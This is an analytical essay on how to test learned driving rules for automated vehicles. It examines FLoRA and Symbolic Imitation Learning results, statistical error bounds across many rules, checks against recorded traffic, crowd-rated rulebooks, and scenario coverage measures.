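Sharifi and Fallah report an accuracy of 1.00 for each of the ten motorway rules in Symbolic Imitation Learning. They define accuracy as the average of precision (the share of firings that are correct) and recall (the share of required firings that occur). They measured both on the examples the program learned the rules from, not on held-out data, so the figure shows only how well the rules fit those examples.

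Sharifi and Fallah constructed about 1,024 situations for each rule, rather than taking them from recorded traffic, and labelled them from their own knowledge of driving. They seem to have listed every possibility, since eight predicates for whether the spaces around the car are occupied and two for whether there is a lane on each side have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Under one rule, a move to the right is unsafe if the space there is occupied or there is no lane. That condition holds in three quarters of the combinations, or 768, which is exactly the number of positive examples in their table. With every combination in the list, there were no new situations left to test the rules on, and a competent search program should score 1.00. That score would not show whether the labels were right.

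Their driving test is better evidence, because the rules did not come from the recordings used in it. The rules controlled a simulated car in traffic from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, for 50 runs of 2,100 metres in each direction. The car had no collisions, while a neural network trained on over 160,000 examples from highD collided in 6 of 50 runs in the direction it had trained on and in 8 of 50 in the other. But even if the runs are independent, 100 runs without a collision only put an upper bound of 3.0% on the collision rate per run, which still allows one collision every 71 kilometres.

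A violation rate of zero can be equally uninformative. In *DRIVE*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) learned a measure of how unusual a movement is compared with human driving, and had a planner keep it below a threshold. They report that the planner violated this learned constraint 0.0% of the time. Since the planner had to satisfy the constraint, the figure shows that the planner worked, but it would be the same if the constraint were a bad one.

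### Many rules at once

FLoRA's full rule set contains 124 rules. If testers compute a 95% upper bound on each rule's error rate, each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low. The expected number of rules whose true error rate exceeds their bound is then up to 124 × 0.05 = 6.2, and testers cannot tell from the test which rules these are. If the chance is exactly 5% for each bound and the bounds fail independently, the probability that at least one fails is 99.8%.

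The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of rules. Each rule must then pass at 99.96% confidence, which gives 95% confidence that all 124 bounds hold.

| Firings without an error | Bound for a single rule | Bound for each of 124 rules, all holding together |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | 17.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.26% |

Keeping the bound at 1% for every rule takes 778 clean firings per rule instead of 299. This is easy for rules that fire often, such as one about staying in lane, but a rule about people in wheelchairs may not fire 778 times in a whole dataset.

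The estimate of six also assumes that nobody used the test to choose the rules. If a learner proposes 2,480 rules, all with error rates just above 7.2%, about 5% of them, or 124, will get through 40 firings without an error. If the developers keep only those, they will have 124 rules with perfect test records, all with true error rates above the 7.2% bound.

Reusing a test set has a similar effect. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) warns that even a withheld test set leaks information if developers evaluate one model after another on it. One engineer told Babu and colleagues that constantly re-splitting the data causes leakage, because it leaves no valid test set. The safest approach is to finalize the rules, then test them once on data that was not used to choose them.

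### Testing the rules together

Rules that pass their tests separately can still conflict with each other. Suppose a second rule tells the car to brake only for an imminent collision when a lorry is following too closely. If a pedestrian is waiting and a lorry is close behind, the give-way rule requires braking but the lorry rule forbids it. Separate tests might never reveal this, because the two conditions seldom occur together. With 124 rules, there are 7,626 pairs to check. A program can list the pairs with incompatible actions and search the held-out data for scenes in which both rules apply. If it finds none, the conflict may still be possible, and testers would have to construct the scene.

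When two rules conflict, the set needs an order of priority, and that order can change what counts as an error. One of Sharifi and Fallah's rules favors moving left if there is a vehicle ahead and the spaces to the left and front left are empty. It also fires in the leftmost lane, where those spaces are empty because there is no road. This would be an error if the rule were used alone, but it does no harm in the full set because the safety rules come first and exclude any move into a lane that does not exist.

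Testers should also look for situations in which no rule fires. Sharifi and Fallah intended the car to overtake on the right when it could not use the left. The rule they obtained for overtaking on the right fires only if the spaces to the left and front left are both occupied. If the left space is occupied but the front left is free, neither overtaking rule fires, even when the right is completely clear. The rule still had an accuracy of 1.00, apparently because the examples had the same gap. Of these examples, 32 were positive, which is the number of combinations in which the rule fires.

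Testers have to count separately how often a rule's exceptions apply. FLoRA's speed-limit rule usually has an exception for overtaking, but Xiong and colleagues found that the exception sometimes vanished in types of traffic where overtaking was rare, such as following another car, leaving a plain speed limit. The two versions give the same result in every scene without overtaking, so even thousands of such scenes cannot distinguish them. Even if the exception matches how people drive, someone still has to decide whether a car should be allowed to speed while overtaking.

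Testers also have to look for rules that are always true. FLoRA is trained only on acceptable driving and to give that driving high scores, which it could do by accepting everything. Two training adjustments, known as regularisation, counteract this. One gradually tightens the thresholds in the predicates, and the other favours "and" over "or". When Xiong and colleagues switched off either adjustment in the car-following scenarios, all the learned rules were trivial, of the form "if true, then true". With the settings they chose, no rules were trivial, but training took 37 passes through the data instead of 11.

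Held-out recordings of good driving cannot expose a trivial rule, because it accepts them all. Listing every combination of true and false values for the rule's predicates does expose it, because a trivial rule is false in none of them. The give-way rule, for example, has three predicates and therefore eight combinations. It is false in exactly one, when someone is waiting, the car can stop comfortably, and the car does not give way. Some rules pass this check but still do nothing, because their conditions never occur together on a real road, and these can be identified by their lack of firings.

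The right rules may also depend on who is present. *Falsification of Driving Systems*, the documentation for the ScenicRules driving benchmark, points to one rulebook for scenarios with vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, and another for scenarios without them.

### FLoRA in simulated traffic

FLoRA has been tested more extensively in driving than most learned rule sets. Xiong and colleagues gave it 63 condition predicates and 20 action predicates, which they designed with the help of a language model and checked by hand. They trained it on all the nuPlan recordings from Singapore, Pittsburgh and Boston and some of those from Las Vegas. The test was a closed-loop simulation, so the car's decisions changed what happened next. Another program proposed 15 plans at a time, FLoRA scored them, and the car followed the one with the best score.

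The researchers compared FLoRA with the expert rules in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023), whose planner won the 2023 nuPlan competition. They ran the test in two modes. In the first, all other road users replayed their recorded movements, and in the second, vehicles adjusted their speed in response to the car.

| Scenario type | Replayed traffic: expert rules | Replayed traffic: FLoRA | Reacting traffic: expert rules | Reacting traffic: FLoRA |
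|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing lane | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Following | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Near static objects | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Near vulnerable road users | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Turning | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Stopping | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Starting | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Stationary | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Traversing | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
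| All | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

By these figures, FLoRA beats the expert rules in five scenario types, ties in two and loses in two when traffic is replayed. When traffic reacts, it wins in six, ties in two and loses in one. The paper's text swaps these two sets of counts. A neural network that rated the same plans without readable rules scored only 0.79 and 0.81 overall. FLoRA also beat the expert rules, by up to 0.06, when other programs proposed the plans. However, its overall lead of 0.02 is small, and the results include no margins of error.

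It is also unclear how new the test situations were. Xiong and colleagues used 90% of their data for training and 10% for validation, which means choosing settings and deciding when to stop training. They do not mention a separate set for a final test or say whether the simulated scenarios were absent from the training data. They did not hold out any of the four cities, so the scores cannot show how FLoRA would perform in a new city.

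The scores may measure the network that FLoRA trains rather than the 124 readable rules extracted from it. During training, the network blends logical operators instead of choosing between them. Suppose it gives "and" a weight of 60% and "or" a weight of 40%, and two predicates, A and B, have the values 0.8 and −0.5. "And" gives −0.5 and "or" gives 0.8. The blend is 0.6 × (−0.5) + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.02, so the network narrowly accepts the plan. To obtain a readable rule, FLoRA keeps only the operator with the larger weight. The resulting rule, "A and B", rejects the same plan with a score of −0.5.

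Xiong and colleagues attribute the scores in their table to the "Scoring Logic Network", but they also describe these scores as results of the learned rules. They do not report the extracted rules' fidelity to the network or a separate run with those rules. The scores of 0.92 and 0.93 are therefore evidence about the network, and the extracted rules could do better or worse.

During training and testing, FLoRA also received the movements that other road users made over the next four seconds of the recording. In replayed traffic, this is perfect information about the future, which no real car has. It removes much of the difficulty of a predicate such as *PedestrianWaiting*, because the software can look up whether a pedestrian at the kerb steps into the road in that time.

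The comparison with the expert rules may be unfair for the same reason. Xiong and colleagues say that they followed Dauner and colleagues in using known futures, but Dauner and colleagues describe a forecast that assumes everyone keeps the same speed and direction. The expert rules score 0.93 and 0.92 in both papers on the scenarios they share. If the expert rules had to rely on forecasts while FLoRA knew the future, that could explain the difference between them. Forecasts do matter in this test, since Dauner and colleagues' planner fell from 0.92 to 0.86 in reacting traffic when they removed its forecasts.

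The results near vulnerable road users matter most for a rule about giving way. In replayed traffic, FLoRA scores 0.93 there and the expert rules score 0.87. In reacting traffic, FLoRA scores 0.87 and the expert rules score 0.89. Only the vehicles react in nuPlan's reacting mode, so the drop in FLoRA's score must come from them rather than from pedestrians responding to the car. Karnchanachari and colleagues left pedestrians and cyclists replaying their recordings because their behaviour is hard to model. *nuPlan-R* (2025) calls the vehicles' simulated behaviour rigid and non-cooperative. Neither mode tests what happens when a pedestrian sees the car slow down and decides to cross.

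The score does not measure giving way either, so a planner that follows the give-way rule can score lower than one that ignores it. nuPlan takes a weighted average of four values between 0 and 1: time to collision (weight 5), progress (5), keeping to the speed limit (4) and comfort (2). It then multiplies the result by penalties for failures such as causing a collision or leaving the road. Suppose the recorded driver drove past the waiting woman. A car that does the same at a safe distance can score 1.00. If a car stops for her and its progress value falls to 0.8, it scores (5 + 4 + 4 + 2)/16 = 0.94.

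The learned thresholds change from one training run to the next. Over five runs, FLoRA's comfort limit for braking averaged 1.045 metres per second squared, with a standard deviation of 0.12. For a car travelling at 10 metres per second, the give-way rule applies to pedestrians at least 43 metres away if the limit is one standard deviation above the average, and at least 54 metres away if it is one standard deviation below. Test results for one run's rules therefore don't apply to the next run's, so developers have to test the system again each time they retrain it.

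## What recorded traffic can show about an ethical rule

nuPlan's score does not measure giving way, but testers can check the give-way rule directly against recordings of human drivers. They compute the rule's predicates from the recorded movements, find every firing, and see whether the driver did what the rule demands.

### From tracks to firings

Checking a rule against recorded traffic takes a map and a track of each road user's position and speed, recorded many times a second. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues divide the map into short stretches of lane and define their predicates by geometry. Two vehicles are in the same lane if the lanes they occupy overlap. One is in front of the other if its rear bumper is further along the road than the other's front bumper. They use such predicates to build rules for German motorways,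 drawing on statutes, court decisions and lawyers' advice, and evaluate the rules on more than 2,500 recorded vehicles. Some rules have exceptions, such as giving a driver a short time to restore a safe distance after another vehicle cuts in.

For the give-way rule, a tester might decide that *PedestrianWaiting* holds when somebody stands within a metre of the kerb at a crossing. Position alone does not show whether that person wants to cross, but the tester can watch the rest of the recording to see whether they crossed after the car passed. That is a fair way to judge what happened, although a car on the road has to decide before it can see what the person does next.

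Checking the rule frame by frame can also miss a violation. Suppose the woman reaches the kerb when a car travelling at 10 metres per second is 40 metres away. The rule fires, because stopping requires only 1.25 metres per second squared. If the driver carries on at the same speed, the car is 25 metres away after 1.5 seconds, and from then on stopping would require more than the comfort limit of 2 metres per second squared. A program that compares conditions and action in each frame would then treat the rule as no longer applying, and might not record a violation. The temporal version of the rule avoids this, because the four seconds for braking run from the moment when the conditions held. The tester then counts one firing and one violation for the whole encounter.

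Suppose the rule fires in 200 recorded encounters and the driver gives way in 120. Drivers then ignored 40% of the firings.

### How often drivers break formal rules

*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) translates German traffic rules into temporal logic and checks two sets of recordings of dense merging traffic against them, one from Germany and one from China. One of the rules is the zipper merge, in which vehicles from a lane that ends take turns with vehicles in the lane beside it.

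| Rule | What the figure measures | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zipper merge | Vehicles that broke the rule | about 1% | over 2% |
| Safe distance to the vehicle ahead | Time spent too close | about 8% | about 4% |
| Safe distance to the vehicle behind when changing lane | Lane changes that were too close | about 25% | about 25% |

The figures depend heavily on the thresholds. Esterle and colleagues assumed a reaction time of one second, which adds 10 metres to the required gap at 36 km/h. They found many more safe-distance violations than an earlier study and attribute the difference to this assumption. *Encoding and monitoring responsibility sensitive safety rules* monitored a different formal definition of safe driving on recorded traffic and found that violations were not frequent with its chosen parameters.

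The comparison between countries is also weak, because the researchers applied German rules to Chinese drivers. One rule requires drivers to go clearly faster than the vehicle they overtake, and drivers in the Chinese recordings broke it far more often. But its threshold of 10 km/h comes from a German court ruling about lorries, so the difference may have little to do with how carefully anyone drove.

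The researchers also used the recordings to find errors in their predicates, which they corrected as they went. They suggest that a violation rate near 100% would probably mean the formal rule is wrong. Even at a rate of 25%, many of the detected violations could be false alarms, and the researchers left a systematic search for these to future work.

One way to handle vague terms is to write each rule twice, with one version that detects certain compliance and another that detects certain violation. A project in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) did this for 111 German traffic rules. The comfort limit in the give-way rule could likewise be treated as a range from 1.13 to 2 metres per second squared. At 10 metres per second, a driver who ignores someone 50 metres away breaks the rule under either limit. A driver who ignores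 the woman at 40 metres breaks it only under the higher limit, so the monitor should report that case as unclear.

None of this work yields a figure for giving way to pedestrians. Esterle and colleagues left out rules that involve pedestrians or cyclists. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, covers junctions, where right of way matters most, but also excludes pedestrians, cyclists and crossings.

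### "Careful drivers do it, so the rule is right"

Anyone who learns rules from driving logs relies on some version of this argument. It holds only if the drivers were careful, and recordings of passing traffic rarely show which drivers were. If testers identify careful drivers by whether they gave way, the argument is circular, so they need an independent sign of care, such as a clean accident record.

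A crash-free recording cannot show that a rule is stricter than it needs to be, because most careless driving ends without a crash. Suppose drivers ignored the give-way rule 300 times and hit nobody. By the same calculation as for clean firings, the chance of a collision each time could still be as high as 1%, which would be far too high. Recordings also contain few examples of plainly bad driving, which is why EvoPlan had to create its own by altering logs.

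Local custom is another problem, because even careful drivers may follow a local habit of not stopping for people at the kerb. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts on automated driving for *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*. One wanted cars to adapt to local conventions about who yields. Another said a car should obey the law even where human drivers routinely ignore it, for example at roundabouts.

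Tracks also leave out the driver's reason. A driver who slows down near the woman may be looking for a parking space. *Brake or Drive* (Rakow and Schwammberger, 2023) discusses drivers who mount the pavement to let an ambulance through, breaking one rule to keep a more important one. A program trained only on the car's movement could learn that driving on the pavement is sometimes acceptable without learning which situations justify it.

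Recorded driving is still useful evidence about whether a rule is workable and what other road users will expect. If the give-way rule made a car brake where hardly any driver does, the drivers behind might not be ready for it. That is a good reason to re-examine the rule, but it doesn't show that the pedestrian should wait.

### The Reasonable Crowd

A recording contains only one response to each situation, so it cannot show whether people would have preferred another. In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) simulated several responses to each of 92 traffic scenarios, 576 drives in total, so that people could compare them. Sixty-five people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, watched pairs of videos of the same scenario and picked the more reasonable driving. All had driven at least 20,000 miles in North America and passed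 a test on easy pairs. They gave 40,560 answers on 1,682 pairs, or about 24 per pair.

To turn these answers into a standard, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every drive a positive score *s*. The predicted chance that people prefer drive 1 to drive 2 is

*s*₁ / (*s*₁ + *s*₂)

so a drive with a score of 3 should beat a drive with a score of 1 in 75% of comparisons. For each pair, the drive with the higher score counted as the right answer.

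The study focused on a rulebook, a set of 14 rules with an order of priority. Avoiding collisions with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users came first, followed by avoiding collisions with vehicles. Speed limits and staying in lane came near the bottom. Each drive gets a violation score for each rule, which is zero if the car kept the rule. Two drives are compared by the most important rule each one broke, and the drive whose broken rule has lower priority ranks higher. If that rule is the same for both, the drive with the smaller violation ranks higher. A drive that hits a vehicle therefore always ranks above one that hits a pedestrian, however well the second keeps the other rules. Some rules are not ranked against each other, such as keeping clear of vehicles on the left and on the right, and the rulebook did not rank 118 pairs of drives.

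Experts designed this rulebook without seeing the answers, so every verdict was a prediction. The researchers compared the rulebook with models trained on the same violation scores, and tested each model on scenarios absent from its training data. A small decision tree, trained in the same way, settled the pairs that the rulebook could not.

| Model | Accuracy on all pairs | Pairs that divided people most | Pairs with most agreement |
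|---|---|---|---|
| Rulebook plus decision tree | 78.4% | 57.4% | 86.8% |
| Decision tree alone | 76.4% | 56.5% | 86.4% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of violations) | 79.1% | 54.3% | 90.4% |
| Random forest (many trees that vote) | 82.3% | 60.9% | 93.3% |

The rulebook scored 78.9% on the pairs it could compare without help. The median participant matched the standard 84.1% of the time, but that figure is slightly inflated because participants' own answers helped set the standard. The overall scores have margins of error of two to four percentage points, which are too wide to show whether the rulebook or logistic regression performed better.

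The random forest predicted people's choices better overall than the rulebook but made a much worse mistake. In one pair of drives, the car hit a vehicle in one and a pedestrian in the other, and 29 of 34 people preferred the drive that hit the vehicle. Both the random forest and logistic regression picked the drive that hit the pedestrian, an error the rulebook could not make. For a car, I would give up four points of average agreement to rule out that error, and Helou and colleagues lean toward the same choice.

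The answers also revealed faults in the rulebook. All 14 people who judged one pair thought the car did not need to change lanes to keep its distance from a pedestrian on the pavement, so the clearance threshold was probably too strict. In another pair, all 14 preferred a car that strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road to one that passed far too close to a vehicle on its right. Under the rulebook, the close pass was better, because keeping to the correct side ranks above keeping clear of other vehicles, however small the violation. The researchers also found that the rulebook needed rules about yielding at crossings. Their example involves a pedestrian who was already crossing, so it does not test a rule about people who are still waiting.

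The study covers only sunny weather on two simple maps, with no traffic lights or bicycles. Other road users did not react to the car, and the videos did not always show clearly whether a collision had occurred.

### Scores for driving in rare scenes

Waymo's engineers have since collected ratings for real scenes. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 4,021 segments, each 20 seconds long. (That would total 22 hours, but the paper reports about 12.) To measure how rare such scenes are, the engineers searched logs covering 6.4 million miles of driving, using hand-written criteria and a language model that can interpret images. The search returned 6,888 miles, or 0.1% of the total. Human reviewers kept about 30% of those miles, or 0.03% of the total.

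Automatic selection does not always need so much correction. For *nuReasoning* (2026), a set of 20,000 clips of unusual scenes, experts confirmed about 82% of the candidates that had passed automatic screening. About 81% of the final clips are in its mildest category, where the car has to yield, slow down or adjust in some other way but there is no near-conflict. A give-way rule is most relevant in these scenes.

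In Waymo's dataset, raters first find the moment when the driver must make a decision. A model proposes up to 64 paths for the next five seconds, a program reduces these to about a dozen, and the raters choose three to score, including at least one they consider appropriate. Each path starts with 10 points. It loses 2 points for being unsafe, breaking the law or reacting late, and 1 point for braking unnecessarily or making inefficient progress. Raters can deduct more if several violations occur together.

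These deductions allow trade-offs that a rulebook would forbid. A car that unlawfully drives past the waiting woman but makes no other mistake scores 8. A car that stops for someone who turns out to be waiting for a bus can also score 8, after losing one point for braking and one for inefficiency, so a tester who has only the totals cannot tell the two cars apart.

A new plan that stays close to a rated path receives that path's score. For a car that starts at 11 metres per second or more, "close" means within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise after three seconds, with wider limits after five. Outside those limits the score falls steeply, but never below 4. A harmless plan that the raters did not consider can therefore get the same score of 4 as one that causes a crash.

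Even so, the ratings are evidence against treating the recorded driver as the standard. Across 19 systems submitted to Waymo's public leaderboard, Xu and colleagues found only a weak relation between how closely a system followed the recorded path and its rating. One of the systems that followed the recorded paths most closely was rated lower than most.

The recorded driver may still influence the raters, because they see how each proposed path fits the recorded movements of other people, who were reacting to the real car. If the real car drove past the woman and she stayed at the kerb, a path that stops for her looks like pointless braking and could lose points. The same decision to stop could earn full marks in a recording where the real car stopped and she stepped out, since a path that drives on would then look like a collision.

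### Finding the cause of a mismatch

When a driver does not follow a rule, the driver may be wrong, the rule may be wrong or lack an exception, or the software may have misread the scene. Misreadings are the easiest to find because a reviewer can watch the video. In the invented recordings, drivers ignored 80 of 200 firings. Suppose a reviewer finds that in 24 of the 80 the person was waiting for a bus, so the rule should not have fired. In another 16, an ambulance was close behind or a police officer was waving traffic on, so the rule needs an exception. Excluding these 40 cases leaves 160 valid firings. Drivers gave way in 120 of them, or 75%, compared with 60% of the original 200.

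The reviewer should also check some of the 120 matches. If the person was waiting for a bus and the driver braked for a speed bump, two errors have produced a false match.

Patterns may help explain the remaining 40 cases. If the same drivers were also speeding or following too closely, the drivers are probably the problem. If nearly all the ignored pedestrians were 25 to 35 metres away, and drivers stopped for anyone further off, the comfort limit is probably too high. If the cases come from one town and drivers elsewhere give way, the cause may be local custom. The reviewer would still have to consult the law and the people who walk there to decide whether that custom is acceptable.

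Sartor and Wyner, in *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, propose a similar division of labour for enforcing traffic rules. A detector, such as a speed camera, records only the action. A separate validator then receives the circumstances and the car's reason, and decides whether an exception or a mitigating factor applies. A self-driving car can log its reason at the time, whereas a tester studying recordings of human drivers usually has to guess the driver's reason.

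### Overtaking a cyclist across a solid line

People sometimes disagree about who is at fault even when all the facts are clear. Suryana and colleagues showed their 18 experts a video in which an automated car is taking a passenger to an important meeting. The car comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. The opposite lane is empty, but the car is not allowed to cross the double solid lines to enter it.

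The researchers asked the experts to predict what would happen next, and some also said what *should* happen. Those who predicted that the car would stay behind mostly cited safety and software that obeys traffic law. Only one, a specialist in law, explicitly said that it should stay behind. Several argued that it should overtake, because following for a long time could make the cyclist uneasy, hold up traffic and frustrate the passenger. Since only some experts made a recommendation, these answers don't show how many favored each option. Later in the interviews, the researchers asked the experts to rank staying behind against two ways of overtaking, but left the analysis of those rankings for future work.

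One expert noted that UK law allows drivers to cross the line to pass a cyclist travelling below 10 mph. A recording of a driver doing this could therefore show that the rule lacks an exception in one country, but show an offence in another. From the interviews, the researchers derived the principle that a car should put safety first and obey the law by default, but may depart from the law for good reason if safety is fully maintained.

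The result depends on whose interests count most. In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) simulated a similar case, based on a real one in which a Tesla stayed behind a cyclist and a human driver overtook illegally. They scored four manoeuvres from the viewpoints of a policymaker, the driver and the cyclist. When the three viewpoints had equal weight, overtaking with the smallest gap ranked first and staying behind ranked last, but other weights changed the order.

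That ranking does little to justify close passes. The method averages each person's score over the whole manoeuvre, so a few dangerous moments have little effect on the result. Coming a metre inside the cyclist's safety distance lowers the cyclist's score at that moment by only 18%. Using the lowest score instead, as the "always" operator does in temporal logic, would give the closest moment its proper weight.

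An exception for overtaking would also have to specify how much empty road the driver needs to see. Suppose the car travels at 10 metres per second and the cyclist at 5, and the car has to gain 30 metres to overtake safely. That takes six seconds, in which the car covers 60 metres and an oncoming car at 15 metres per second covers 90, so the driver needs a clear view of at least 150 metres. A driver who crossed the line with a view of only 80 metres and happened to meet nobody would leave much the same track as one who could see far enough.

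## How much of the rare has been covered

Recorded traffic may contain many drivers who overtake a cyclist without seeing far enough ahead, but none who then meet an oncoming car. Coverage, the share of relevant situations that a set of tests contains, should reveal such gaps. But testers calculate it in several ways, and a set of tests with 100% coverage by one measure may have very low coverage by another.

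### Four kinds of coverage

| What testers count | Example for the give-way rule | What 100% means |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario classes in the recordings | Zebra crossings, side roads, bus stops | Every class on the list has an example |
| Ranges of parameters | Distance to the pedestrian, in steps of 10 metres | Every step has a test |
| Combinations of conditions | Somebody is waiting, but the car cannot stop comfortably | Every chosen combination has a test |
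| Probability on the road | Share of future encounters that belong to a class already seen | The car will meet no new class |

A class with one example adds as much to the percentage of classes covered as a class with a thousand, so it helps to also record how often each situation has occurred. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) includes this frequency under "situation coverage".

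A few tests can cover the full range of every parameter and still miss most combinations. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes more than 1,000 simulated conflicts between a car and a vulnerable road user that vary in five parameters. The researchers divided the angle of approach into eight intervals and the initial distance into nine, and had at least one test in every interval. Nine well-chosen scenes could have covered all these intervals, because each scene fills one interval of each parameter. If the other three parameters had five intervals each, there would be 8 × 9 × 5³ = 9,000 combinations, and 1,000 scenes could cover at most about 11% of them.

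An interval can also count as covered when it has been tested on only one side of the point where a rule's result changes. With a comfort limit of 2 metres per second squared and a speed of 10 metres per second, the give-way rule applies to pedestrians at least 25 metres away. A test at 29 metres covers the interval from 20 to 30 metres, but leaves distances below 25 metres untested. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, recommend concentrating on extremes like this boundary, because failures are more likely there.

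Many failures happen only when two things go wrong together, so *WM-Cov* (2026) scores a set of tests on both individual features and pairs of features, then takes a weighted average. This average can also hide a gap. With equal weights, a set that contains all the individual features but only 40% of the pairs scores 70%.

Suppose a tester wants to try the give-way rule with ten features that may be present or absent, such as rain, darkness, a parked van, a wheelchair and a lorry close behind. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, but six scenes are enough to cover every pair of features with both present, both absent, and each present without the other. One scene has none of the features. Each feature is present in three of the other five scenes, and since there are ten ways to choose three scenes out of five, each feature can have a different set of three. Any two features then occur together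 at least once, because three plus three is more than five, and each also occurs without the other. Covering every triple in the same way takes twelve scenes. The tester can't count on meeting these scenes on the road, so they have to be staged or simulated.

A tester should also show that each of the rule's conditions matters by itself. For the give-way rule, this takes one scene with a pedestrian waiting and enough room for the car to stop comfortably, one with nobody waiting, and one with a pedestrian waiting too close for a comfortable stop. If the rule also fires in the last scene, the comfort condition has no effect. Similarly, testing FLoRA's speed-limit rule only in scenes without overtaking could not reveal that its exception had vanished.

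### What 100% means in a scenario database

De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, tried four measures of coverage on highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. They treated each of more than 100,000 vehicles in turn as the car under study and extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories. The most common category, following a vehicle at steady speed, had 102,308 examples, while the rarest, merging into an occupied lane, had 819.

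One measure of coverage pairs tags that describe the surroundings, such as "truck" or "changing lane left", with scenario categories. With 18 tags and ten categories, there are 180 pairs. If a pair has *N* scenarios and the tester wants at least *n*, the pair scores *N*/*n*, up to a maximum of 1. Coverage is the average score across all pairs.

For *n* = 10, coverage was 100%. The rarest pair, in which the car changes lane ahead of another vehicle while a vehicle nearby moves to the right, had 12 examples. If a rule fired correctly in all 12, its error rate there could still be as high as 22%, by the same bound that applies to any record without errors. For *n* = 100, nine pairs have too few examples, but average coverage, based on the researchers' counts, is still 96.6% because the other 171 pairs have at least 100 each.

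The other measures show how much of the recorded traffic the ten categories describe. About 75% of all moments belonged to at least one scenario. In the rest, there was no other vehicle, or none did anything the categories describe. Adding the category "no vehicle ahead" would raise the figure to 100%. Replacing all ten categories with "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere" would also raise it to 100%, but a tester would learn almost nothing from them.

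De Gelder and colleagues also counted the share of nearby vehicles that played a main part in some scenario. The share reached 100% only for vehicles up to 10 metres ahead in the same lane. It fell when they included neighbouring lanes or vehicles behind, because few of the scenario categories involve those. For their last measure, they also checked that a vehicle was part of a scenario for as long as it was nearby, and the results were similar or slightly lower.

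None of these measures can detect a road user whom the recording missed. De Gelder and colleagues call this a lack of completeness and leave its measurement to future work. They also warn that false detections can raise coverage, since a cut-in that never happened still counts towards its category. A database can also reach 100% coverage without containing anything relevant to a particular rule. For example, highD was recorded on German motorways, which have no pedestrian crossings, so the give-way rule would never apply in it.

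### Cheaper labels

Someone has to sort the scenes into classes before anyone can calculate coverage by class. In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) estimate that a person needs 10 to 15 minutes per scene, so their 90,000 scenes from a fleet of automated vehicles would take at least 15,000 hours. They wanted to know which of 68 types of conflict each scene contained, such as a vehicle turning across another's path. The types come from a large American study of everyday driving.

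The researchers trained a vision-language model on a small set of labelled scenes and used it to label 80,000 more. They then trained a much smaller network, SCOUT, to predict those labels from numbers that the car's perception software had already calculated. SCOUT takes 7.3 seconds per scene, compared with 69.4 for the large model. On one graphics card, processing the whole collection takes under eight days with SCOUT and 72 with the large model.

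On 2,000 test scenes, SCOUT had an F1 score of 0.80 and the large model 0.84. (F1 combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1.) A simple statistical model using the same inputs scored 0.58. However, the labels used as correct answers came from a mostly automated annotator, so the scores largely measure agreement between programs.

Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. The large model reportedly got every label right in 76.2% of scenes but only 84.5% of individual labels right. For both figures to be correct, about 65% of the labels in the remaining scenes would have to be wrong.

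Good average scores are weak evidence of accuracy on the rarest classes, and Yildiz and colleagues report scores only for groups of conflict types. Suppose a conflict occurs in one scene in 10,000, and the program wrongly reports it in one in 1,000. In 90,000 scenes, there would be about nine real examples and 90 false reports. The class would look well covered even if the program had missed all nine. A person could check those reports in about 15 to 25 hours, so SCOUT seems more useful for finding candidates than for certifying that a rare class is present. The conflict types also describe how vehicles' paths meet, so testers of the give-way rule would have to add their own types.

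### The chance of meeting something new

The unseen mass is the probability that the next situation belongs to a class that has not yet occurred. It may seem impossible to estimate from recordings that by definition do not contain such classes, but the classes that occurred exactly once provide the necessary information. The mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on this problem while trying to break German ciphers in the Second World War, as *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) recounts. Their estimate is

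unseen mass ≈ number of classes seen exactly once / number of observations

To see why this works, suppose 10,000 recorded encounters with people near the kerb are sorted into classes, and 120 classes occur only once. If one encounter is removed, its class is missing from the remaining 9,999 only if it was the sole example. So 120 of the 10,000 encounters would have been surprises given the rest, and the estimate is 1.2%. About one in 83 future encounters should therefore belong to a class that the recordings lack.

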